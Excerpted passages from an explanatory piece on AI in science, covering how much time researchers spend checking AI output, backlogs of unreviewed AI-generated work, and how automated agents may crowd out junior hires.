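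Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, Codreanu told Hall. All of this is self-reported, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Usage data also show that people still do much of the checking. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT and found that, after about a third of their requests, they followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer.

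These losses resemble crowd-out at firms that win visas, where a hundred wins added only about 39 graduates. In both cases, counting what arrives overstates what the organisation gains. But a displaced engineer can work for another firm, so the country may lose nothing, while untested hypotheses and unreviewed code are no use to anyone until someone tests or reviews them. The backlog does keep some of its value, because the laboratory can work through it if it gets more chips or an AI system that can check results reliably.

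Automated researchers could also crowd out human hires. If a company hires fewer junior programmers because it has agents, it loses the reviewing and releasing those people would have done. Demirer and colleagues compared individual programmers, so their estimates leave out people a company decided not to hire.
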